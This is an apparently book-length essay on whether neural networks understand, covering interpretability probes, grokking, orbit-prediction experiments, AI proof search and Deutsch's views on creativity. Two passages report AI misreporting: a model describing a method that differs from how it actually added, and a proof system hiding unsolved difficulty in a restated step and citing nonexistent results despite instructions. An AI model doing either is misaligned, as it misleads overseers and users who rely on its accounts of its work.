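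The evidence that a network has concepts comes from the activity of its units. At each layer, this activity is a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Many researchers think that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the concept. A model has more concepts than units, so the directions overlap, and researchers train a second network to separate them. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge.

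Activity that merely accompanied mentions of the bridge could have passed those tests, so the researchers also forced the activity to ten times its normal maximum. When they then asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the model uses the direction to produce its answers. Researchers still dispute how reliably the separating networks find a model's own concepts and how often they produce artefacts.

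For facts that change, the best evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which a single move can turn over several of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. The network produced legal moves even in games from a quarter of the game tree that they had excluded from its training. They then trained a probe, a small separate program that uses a network's activity to predict something, in this case what was on each of the 64 squares. The probe's error rate fell as low as 1.7%.

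Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a much simpler probe is almost perfectly accurate if it looks for "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. This answers the objection that a powerful enough probe could work out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Both teams also altered the board inside the network, which then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. So the network was using its board to choose moves, although Nanda's team found that it did so less reliably towards the end of a game, perhaps because cruder rules take less computation when few moves are left.

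### A network that learns clock arithmetic

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is another experiment by Nanda and colleagues, from 2023, which trained a one-layer network on modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock. Seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, so 7 + 8 = 3. Nanda and colleagues used 113 numbers instead of 12, so 55 + 71 = 13. They trained the network on part of the addition table, giving it pairs of numbers with their sums but not the rule.

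The network soon reached 100% accuracy on these pairs, but its accuracy on the rest of the table stayed low because it had memorised the examples. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking. Someone first noticed it in another network after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday.

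Nanda and colleagues studied the weights and switched off parts of the network, and worked out that it was adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is a turn of 360/12 = 30 degrees, so 7 is a turn of 210 degrees and 8 is a turn of 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full circle plus 90 degrees, and 90 degrees is 3. Going round the circle has the same effect as dividing by 12 and keeping the remainder, so the division isn't needed.

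A network has no dial to turn, but it can represent each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and it can multiply and add. The cosine of the sum of two angles is

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

For 7 and 8 this gives

(−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0

The matching formula for the sine, sin a cos b + cos a sin b, gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, which represents 3.

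To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score, the cosine of the angle that remains after turning back by c:

cos(a + b − c)

The score is highest, at 1, when nothing remains, but the cosine is nearly flat around its peak. On the 12-hour clock the neighbours of the right answer score 0.87, and on a dial with 113 numbers they score more than 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network solves this by running several clocks at different speeds. A clock that turns five times as fast gives the neighbours a very low score. It gives some other wrong answers a high score, but the slow clock gives those a low one. The scores for 7 + 8 are as follows.

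| Candidate | Slow clock | Fast clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. For its 113 numbers, the trained network used five speeds.

The method developed gradually, even though accuracy jumped suddenly. At various points in training, Nanda and colleagues switched off the parts that added angles to test the rest alone, then switched off the rest to test those parts alone. The angle-adding parts had already formed while accuracy on the unseen pairs was still poor, and the jump came later, as the memorised answers faded. Training included a penalty for large weights, which is higher when a network stores thousands of separate answers. The networks made the jump only when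 training included this penalty or another pressure towards simpler solutions.

On the compact-model account, this network understands addition on its dial. Its method is correct, works for pairs that were not in its training data, and replaces a long table. Nobody wrote the method into the network, so unlike Block's table, it does not display its makers' intelligence. On the ability account, it understands very little, because it can't receive a question about a dial with 114 numbers. It can't explain anything either, and there is no reason to think it is conscious.

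Beckmann and Queloz go further and say that the circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. That seems too generous. The circuit uses a trigonometric identity to get its answers, but a system can use a fact without grasping it as the reason why its answers are right, just as a sundial uses the Earth's rotation to show the time without understanding it.

### Adding by one method and describing another

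Large language models add in a messier way. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. As Beckmann and Queloz describe the finding, several routes run in parallel. One gives a rough total near 92, another gives the last digit, 5, and a third gives the last two digits, 95. Together they favour 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

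The model's description correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but it misdescribes how the model got the answer. Most likely, the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain carrying from the many explanations people have written. It learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made correct totals more probable, and nothing in that process required its explanation to match its method. A model's description of its own workings is therefore weak evidence of how it works. The description also passes for human, since it is the one a person would give.

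It would be a mistake to conclude that the model doesn't understand addition. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and they often state wrong ones if asked. If understanding is the grasp of an explanation, the schoolbook account may even count in the model's favour, as long as the model can put it to use, for instance by finding the mistake in a pupil's sum. What the finding does undermine is the habit of treating a good explanation as a view of the process behind the answer. With pupils that habit works reasonably well, because a child who explains carrying correctly usually does sums that way. (When a model writes out its working before it answers, the case is different, since the written steps can affect the answer.)

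Beckmann and Queloz describe the inside of a language model as a motley mix of mechanisms, some principled and some crude, with little central control. In work on syllogisms, researchers found a circuit that followed the logical form correctly, but other circuits responded to whether the premises were plausible and sometimes outweighed it. A model can therefore contain a principle and not apply it. People take shortcuts too, though Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them. If they are right, asking whether a model understands arithmetic or logic is too coarse a question, because it may understand in one case and guess in the next, and a correct answer doesn't show which it did.

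### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In astronomy, accurate prediction came before understanding. Kepler's laws predicted where the planets would be. Newton's laws explained why, and also applied to moons, comets and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned the laws that explain them.

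The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets whose orbits were shaped like those of known planets around other stars. They turned the planets' positions into 20 billion tokens and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next token. In solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted positions a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was still about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was.

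By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if the network already relied on this law, it should need only a few examples to learn to output the force. They trained it further on examples of forces and then used symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas, to find the one that best described its outputs. For one sample of solar systems the best formula was

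F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which leaves out distance altogether. Five samples gave five different formulas, all of them wrong. For comparison, the researchers gave a very simple program the true positions, velocities and masses. From the same examples of forces it recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples were good enough.

In these simulations a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network two known forces from each solar system in the test, which left only the distance to vary. When they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, the formula was still wrong, with the force falling off exponentially with distance.

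The network can thus predict orbits well without having the law of gravity in any form it can readily reuse. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa applies this lesson to the models that scientists hope will predict how untested drugs and unfamiliar proteins behave. He says that even for basic mechanics, "there seems to be a long way to go".

Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on networks trained on Othello, and the results were less favorable than those from probes. When they trained the networks further to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes that didn't affect which moves were legal. The networks had kept only as much of the board as they needed for their task. The earlier training still helped with other tasks. After learning to predict moves, a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) could learn to identify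 which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that training. Probes and further training can give different results because a probe shows what information is present in a network, while further training shows what the network can easily build on.

### Whether size or training explains the failure

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary on the experiment, objects that the network was too small to tell us much about AI in general. The largest language models have about ten thousand times as many weights, and some abilities have appeared only in larger models. Vafa and colleagues did test three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model was given a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor, but the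 test used only five solar systems and the instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces, so this is weak evidence about large models.

A stronger reply is that training left the network without an accurate map of space. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the original network and found that it represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. An untrained network treats neighbouring intervals as unrelated, and training had only partly corrected this. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of computing 1/r². In experiments with similar networks, more data brought diminishing returns and a larger internal representation hardly helped, but using far fewer intervals helped a great deal.

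Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on the coordinates, adding some noise so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. These networks predicted orbits better than those that used tokens, but they had learned something closer to Kepler's ellipses than to Newton's law of force. Probes could read the dimensions of each ellipse from the networks' activity with a score of 0.998 out of 1, but the force with a score of only about 0.9. The networks had access to a hundred past positions and apparently fitted an ellipse to them.

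Forces appeared when Liu and colleagues let a network see only the two latest positions. Two points are too few to fix an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's laws. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the mass. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions has to compute something like that last term, and probes could read the force from it with a score of 0.999.

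This network was worse at predicting orbits than the ones that fitted ellipses, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy therefore favoured Kepler's method. The researchers had to add a restriction to get Newton's, and they chose it because they knew that two positions are enough under Newton's laws. They describe it as a minimal assumption, that what happens next depends on the present state and not on a long history, but it is still physics that people supplied. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe can detect only what someone has thought to look for, and that their network represents force but cannot write down a law.

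Their results refute the idea that an ordinary transformer can't represent forces, but they support Vafa and colleagues' main point that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee it. There is also a limit that no training can remove. As *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) explains, two different force laws can produce exactly the same circular orbit. Suppose that one pull weakens with the square of the distance, while another grows in proportion to it. If they are equally strong at the planet's distance, the planet moves in the same circle at the same speed under either. At twice the distance, the first is a quarter as strong and the second twice as strong. No recording of that one circle, however long, can show which law is true, and someone has to make an observation at another distance. (This does not excuse the network in the orbit experiment, whose training data contained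 ellipses of many sizes.)

Other work finds a similar gap between predicting data and capturing the principles behind it. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) reports that networks designed for tables of numbers interpolate physical measurements well but show no sign of using the rule that units in a physical law must balance. According to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), current astronomy models fall well short of recovering the compact description that the physics implies.

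All these networks learned from measurements or other numbers. A large language model has also read Newton, so when it gives the right law for a planet, we can't tell whether it worked the law out or remembered it. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and Melchior, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models in invented worlds with laws of motion unlike our own. The model proposes experiments, sees how objects move, then explains the law in words and writes a program that applies it. Of eleven leading models tested in the spring of 2026, since overtaken by newer ones, the best passed half of the worlds. A model that passes has used a law and given an explanation of it that it could not have copied from its training text, which on the ability account is good evidence of understanding. The models consistently failed in worlds where the law depended on something hidden that they had to infer from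 the motion, as Newton inferred gravity.

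## Solving problems by proposing and checking

When wrong answers are easy to reject, a system can solve a problem by producing many candidates and keeping any that pass a test. This takes a proposer and a checker, and the checker doesn't have to be able to find the answer. Someone who doesn't know how to factorise 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97 and see that these are its factors. A system that works this way can solve problems with less understanding than a person would need, though how much less depends on the quality of the proposals.

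### Building on the best candidates

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, used a language model as its proposer. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which concerns a grid with three positions along each dimension, where lines can wrap around the edges. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find how large one can be. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, so there are 2^6561, or about 10^1975, possible collections. Yet a computer can check a collection of 500 points in a moment, because any two points determine the third point on their line and it only has to go through 124,750 pairs.

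FunSearch looked for short programs that construct cap sets, and it worked in a loop.

1. People supply a simple starting program and a scoring function, which here counts the points in a valid cap set.
2. The language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes a new variation.
3. The checker runs the new program and scores the result.
4. The system stores the program if it scores well, and returns to step 2.

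In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. A bigger example doesn't settle how big cap sets can get, so Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, are too generous in crediting FunSearch with solving the cap set problem. *The Little Scientist* (2026) contrasts such evolutionary search, where many copies of the loop can run at once, with hypothesis testing, which it treats as sequential because each test depends on what the last one revealed.

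AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and applied the same loop to much longer programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that the language model does not change during the search, so all progress accumulates in the stored programs. The main example in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve reduced this to 48 by improving a program that searches for such methods. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve also improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than fifty open mathematical problems.

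People designed the search procedure in both systems, and the model did only step 2. *AgentDiscover* describes a newer arrangement in which only the checker is fixed. The model decides how to search, writes its own tools and runs experiments before it submits a candidate.

### How many tries a search needs

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Let E be the expected number of tries. The search always needs one try, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it began, so

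E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p

The average number of tries needed is 1/p. After that many tries, the chance of at least one success is about 63%, and reaching 99% takes about 4.6 times as many.

If the answer is a particular 40-digit number, a blind guess is right about once in 10^40 tries. At a billion guesses a second, that would take around 3 × 10^23 years. A proposer that is right once in a million tries would need a million on average, which takes a thousandth of a second at the same speed. It has reduced the search by a factor of 10^34, and

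log₂(10^34) ≈ 113

so it supplies about 113 bits of guidance. The whole answer contains about 133 bits. Trial and error supplies the other 20.

Guidance can also come from the checker. If a checker reports how many leading digits are right, even a blind guesser can fix the first digit, then the second, and finish within 400 tries. Evolutionary systems depend on scores of this kind, because a program that finds a slightly larger cap set is a good starting point for a better program. A proof checker gives no such guidance, because it rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects nonsense.

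### Searching for formal proofs

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that uses models to judge unfinished proofs. The system starts from a Lean file that states a theorem and has the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for any missing step, where the proof should be. A language model edits the file, Lean tries to compile it, and the error messages go back to the model. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model adds a note on lessons from the session, and the next session starts from there.

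The full version keeps a pool of unfinished proofs. Cheaper models compare them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turns the comparisons into ratings like those of chess players. It uses the ratings to choose which proofs to develop. It can also pass a gap in a proof to AlphaProof, an earlier program that Google DeepMind trained to prove theorems in Lean.

One of the problems it solved, open since 1996, concerns numbers whose digits are all 0 or 1 in base 3, and numbers with the same property in base 4. The question is whether the sums of one number of each kind make up at least some fixed fraction of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets. In the session the team describes, the model proposed that they don't and outlined a proof. AlphaProof filled every gap but one. The model then split the remaining step into three smaller ones, using the fact that some powers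 of 3 and 4 are close together, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. AlphaProof proved all three steps.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the system on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. They later tried a basic version, which only alternated between the model and Lean, on the nine solved Erdős problems. It solved all nine, but cost more on the hardest. They did not run the basic version on the problems the full version had failed to solve.

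Newer models have done better with simpler setups. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested several of them once on each of the same 492 conjectures, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a sample of 100. In November, *Eureka* (2026) reported that a public service built on an open-weight model had proved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Lean's checking took 9% of the running time and the model's writing took 86%. Researchers now also use the method outside pure mathematics. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) applies it to algorithms for simulating chemistry on quantum computers.

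The formula 1/p is only a rough guide to these systems because their attempts are not independent. A model that misinterprets a problem may make the same mistake a thousand times, in which case more attempts hardly help.

### Whether the guidance is understanding

The 113 bits measure how much a proposer narrows the search, but not how it does so. A proposer that had seen the first 34 digits of the answer in a leaked document would supply 113 bits from memory. One that had solved many similar problems might supply them from habit, having learned what such answers tend to look like. One that had worked out why the digits must be what they are would also supply 113 bits. We can only tell the three apart by changing the problem. The proposer that relies on memory then fails at once, and the one that relies on habit fails when the new problem looks like the old ones but works differently.

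A system can't prove an open conjecture by remembering the answer. Some of what AlphaProof Nexus did also goes beyond habit, at least on the ability account of understanding. The model identified which step had failed, recognized that it was too big and found smaller steps that would work instead. But when Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best-rated attempts on problems that the system had failed to solve, they found that it often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words. It did this even when instructed not to. Other attempts relied on nonexistent results that the model attributed to the mathematical literature.

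The guidance is therefore a mixture of habit and understanding that varies from one attempt to the next. A person who confused restating a theorem with making progress on it would not get far alone. A system with a reliable checker such as Lean can make this mistake repeatedly and still succeed, because the checker rejects every failed attempt and only one attempt has to pass.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

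Two results from 2026 show what good proposals can achieve. The first concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers, such as x, y and z, and calculate equally many outputs from them by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. Where it isn't zero, the map doesn't flatten the region, and nearby points go to different places. The Jacobian conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points go to the same place, however far apart they are.

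Squaring shows how these properties can differ. Numbers near 2 all have different squares, but 2 and −2 have the same square. Squaring is not a counterexample to the conjecture, because its stretching factor changes from place to place and is zero at 0. In one dimension the conjecture is easy to prove, because the only polynomials with a constant stretching factor are those whose graphs are straight lines.

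On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. He credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. Writing u for 1 + xy, the three outputs are

u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)

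y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For instance, the third output for the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check the rest, and calculating the determinant takes only a little longer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

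The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why a brute-force search was unlikely to find the counterexample. It consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, so their Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree has 1,330 coefficients. All but the constant one must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, and with so many more equations than unknowns we would normally expect no solution.

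Only 16 of the counterexample's 360 coefficients are non-zero, and those 16 are whole numbers from −3 to 12. Even someone who knew to look for 16 non-zero whole numbers between −12 and 12 would have about 3 × 10^49 maps to try. Changing the variables turns this counterexample into others, so a search wouldn't need to find this exact one. But blind search would still be hopeless unless counterexamples were extraordinarily common.

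Mathematicians later found a reason the map works. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways, depending on which factor stands alone. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. Changing a pair slightly moves its roots only slightly, so we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor, and nearby pairs give different cubics. The conjecture ruled out this combination. The last step is to choose a three-dimensional family of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can show by calculation that one choice works, but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

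Max Weinreich, a mathematician who opposes any use of AI in the subject, writes in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that the counterexample is easy to verify but its origin is much harder to see. The numbers rule out blind guessing, so the search was heavily guided. We can't tell from the formula alone whether the model grasped the idea about cubics or reached the same map through algebra that happened to work.

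### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has nearly 2n such pairs, since each point inside it has four others at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. A grid with a spacing of 1/5 has more, because each point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 1. Four are five steps away along the grid lines, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Finer spacings can give more still, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He expected that for any exponent c above 1, such as 1.01, there would be fewer than n^c such pairs once n was large enough.

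In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The proof shows that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Nine mathematicians checked it and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues).

The idea is to build a pattern in many dimensions and flatten it onto the plane. As a simple example, draw f arrows of length 1 in different directions. Starting from one point, follow some of the arrows and skip the others. There are 2^f ways to do this, so we reach 2^f points, and each has f neighbours at distance 1, because we can add or remove any one arrow. The pattern is the shadow of an f-dimensional cube. Here the number of neighbours grows only in proportion to f. If it grew like c^f, for some c above 1,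 while the number of points n grew like C^f, each point would have about

c^f = n^(log c / log C)

neighbours, which is n to a fixed power, as the disproof requires. (The full proof also has to allow for points near the edge of the pattern, which have fewer neighbours.)

The model used algebraic number theory to get so many neighbours. We can treat Erdős's grid as the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists study larger systems of the same kind, called number fields, which include the solutions of more complicated equations and have more dimensions. The model used an infinite sequence of these fields with more and more dimensions. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s supplies fields in which the points don't thin out too fast. A counting argument close to one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh then shows there are enough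 steps of length 1.

Mathematicians already had most of these tools but had not combined them in this way. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that in any single number field, the natural generalisation of Erdős's construction gives the same main result as the original grid, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. A search that relied on improvements in a score would have had none to guide it. Scoring examples by counting distances would have been impossible anyway, because ε is about 6 × 10^−38 with the numbers in the mathematicians' version, and n^(1+ε) doesn't reach even 2n until n has about 5 × 10^36 digits.

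The nine disagree about how original the proof is. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, was less surprised once he saw that it was a natural, though far from easy, generalisation of the old grid. He thinks people missed it because few good mathematicians know the relevant theory and would also persist with number fields in a long attempt to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them. Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried to build a counterexample himself, warns against calling a finished proof obvious. Arul Shankar goes furthest, concluding that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

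Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction then takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. With 20 bits of hints, that would be about a million, as it was for the proposer of the 40-digit number. For the unit distance problem, Gowers imagines three hints: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and use number fields of increasing degree while keeping certain primes small. The first takes only one bit to write down, but he counts it as worth more because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. His hunch is that the total is fairly short, and much shorter than for a related theorem that Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved with several surprising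 ideas. He admits that he is speculating. He also says that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

This result is harder than the Jacobian counterexample to explain as guessing. The proof was in ordinary mathematical prose, and the model produced it in a single run. Most of its recorded reasoning consists of attempts to build a counterexample. Shankar observes that it went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the one that succeeded. With no proof checker to sort the good ideas from the bad, the model had to do much of the sorting itself. On the ability account, this is good evidence of some understanding. But as Wood points out, one published success doesn't show how often the same kind of model has claimed a proof and been wrong. (Whether such a search counts as creative is a separate question, which the next section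 takes up.)

### Problems without a cheap checker

In most of science, checking is slow. A million tries at one laboratory test a day would take over 2,700 years, so a proposer that is right once in a million is useless there. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that AI has made ideas abundant, while testing them is still slow and expensive. Its examples include a search for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two drugs, and an AI system called Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert, but they show how often a proposer must be right when every try needs an experiment.

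Other questions have no agreed test. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), on machine learning in physics, says there is no clear measure of scientific discovery. A system can propose a hundred flaws in a theory or a hundred plausible explanations for an odd result, but a physicist still has to pick out the interesting ones. Even in mathematics, a formal proof shows only that a statement follows from the definitions as written. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the formal version accidentally allows zero, a system can "disprove" the theorem with 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. Similarly, a system built by Tsoukalas and colleagues proved versions of two Erdős problems that used the wrong notion of density, and had to solve them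 again after a correction. Klowden and Tao add that it is hard to check automatically whether a proof gives insight or whether a question is worth pursuing.

Something has to judge proposed solutions, but it doesn't follow that science will always need human judges, as some people conclude. Models already do some of the judging. AlphaProof Nexus uses them to rate unfinished proofs. In Aletheia, another system from Google DeepMind, one model writes a proof in ordinary language and another looks for flaws and sends it back for revision. Aletheia had the best result in a February 2026 contest, solving six of ten unpublished research problems within a week. Weinreich expects companies to offer machines as referees too, although he thinks this would be bad for mathematics. Robots can run some experiments, but automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields, and don't make cells grow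 any faster.

The models' judgment is still unreliable. AlphaProof Nexus's own judges gave their highest ratings to the attempts that hid the difficulty in one step or cited imaginary results. METR found a similar weakness when models scored philosophical arguments. When right answers are rare, even a judge with a small error rate can accept mostly wrong ones. A judge that wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a thousand will accept about a thousand wrong answers for every right one if only one candidate in a million is right. If one candidate in ten is right, the same judge will accept about nine wrong answers for every thousand right ones. Better proposers therefore reduce the need for human judges even if the machine judges don't improve.

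## Whether new ideas require a special kind of creativity

Good proposals make a search short, but something has to produce them. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that the most important proposals, new explanations, come from an ability that people have and today's AI lacks altogether. If he is right, a machine without this ability might continue to settle conjectures posed by people, but it could never have come up with evolution or relativity. Other accounts of creativity require less, and by some of them, the 2026 results in mathematics are already creative.

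### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of how knowledge grows. His argument has five steps.

1. Knowledge grows when people guess explanations, criticise them by argument and experiment, and keep the ones that survive.
2. Nobody can derive an explanation from data. Observations can count against a guess, but they don't supply it.
3. A computer with enough memory and time can run any program, so no explanation that one mind can reach is permanently out of reach for another.
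4. The ability to create explanations is therefore all or nothing.
5. A system without the ability may be very useful, but it can't originate an idea that depends on a new explanation.

The first two steps apply to people as much as to machines. Physicists know that the Sun shines because hydrogen nuclei fuse in its core, but no telescope image contains that idea. Someone had to guess it, and others had to look for faults in the guess. A system that only extracted patterns from data would presumably never arrive at it. But a language model can guess a hundred possible explanations and reject those that fail a test. The second step therefore excludes it only if none of its guesses is ever a new explanation, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

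Deutsch defended the third step in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that brains are universal computers limited only by memory and speed, and that people could add more of both. He also says that if someone lacked the part of the brain that love depends on, an artificial part that sent the same signals would do the same job.

This is a good reason to think that anyone who can explain things in general can, with enough help, explain anything that can be explained, but it doesn't rule out something that can explain only a few things. A pocket calculator, for example, does real arithmetic without being a universal computer. Similarly, something might be able to create explanations in one field but not in others. Deutsch needs a separate argument against that possibility, and in the interview he argues mostly from particular cases.

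### Chess, the smartphone and a cat

Patel asked whether someone could train a network on financial history and have it make a trillion dollars. Deutsch answered that a machine might profit from trades too complicated for anyone else to look for, but that the profit would really come from its inventor's idea of how to look. When Patel objected that systems like AlphaZero learn from an almost blank network, Deutsch said that this could work in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. His example was the idea that a smartphone would be good to have, at a time when most people thought it wouldn't work. "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which for Deutsch means a program capable of every kind of thinking that people are capable of.)

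Chess is easier to train on than the economy because AlphaZero could play itself millions of times and find out who had won each game, while nobody can score a product that doesn't exist yet. Richard Meadows makes this point in Deep Dish and expects reinforcement learning to yield a collection of specialised tools. One of his readers replies that evolution gave people creativity by selecting for generally useful abilities, not for the ability to solve relativity, and that enough reinforcement learning might do the same. Meadows finds this closer to a magical invocation than an argument. Still, a shortage of rewards is a practical obstacle, whereas Deutsch claims that no amount of such training would be enough unless it produced an AGI.

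It is fair to credit the trading machine's inventor, who knew what kind of trade it should look for. It is less fair to credit a language model's developers or user. Suppose someone asks a model for product ideas and one of them makes a fortune. The developers had never thought of the product, and the user only asked a question. Block made the same distinction between a table, which displays its programmers' intelligence, and a program with general methods, which may not.

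Patel's other counterexample was a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. It looks as if the cat has guessed how the door works and tested the guess. Deutsch denies that this is creativity, even of a limited kind. He says the cat's genes carry a sophisticated program for jumping onto branches, which happens to work on handles too. Likewise, a wolf can chase a rabbit through trees that no wolf has ever seen. But animals can't tell a story about the chase, and Deutsch regards storytelling as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

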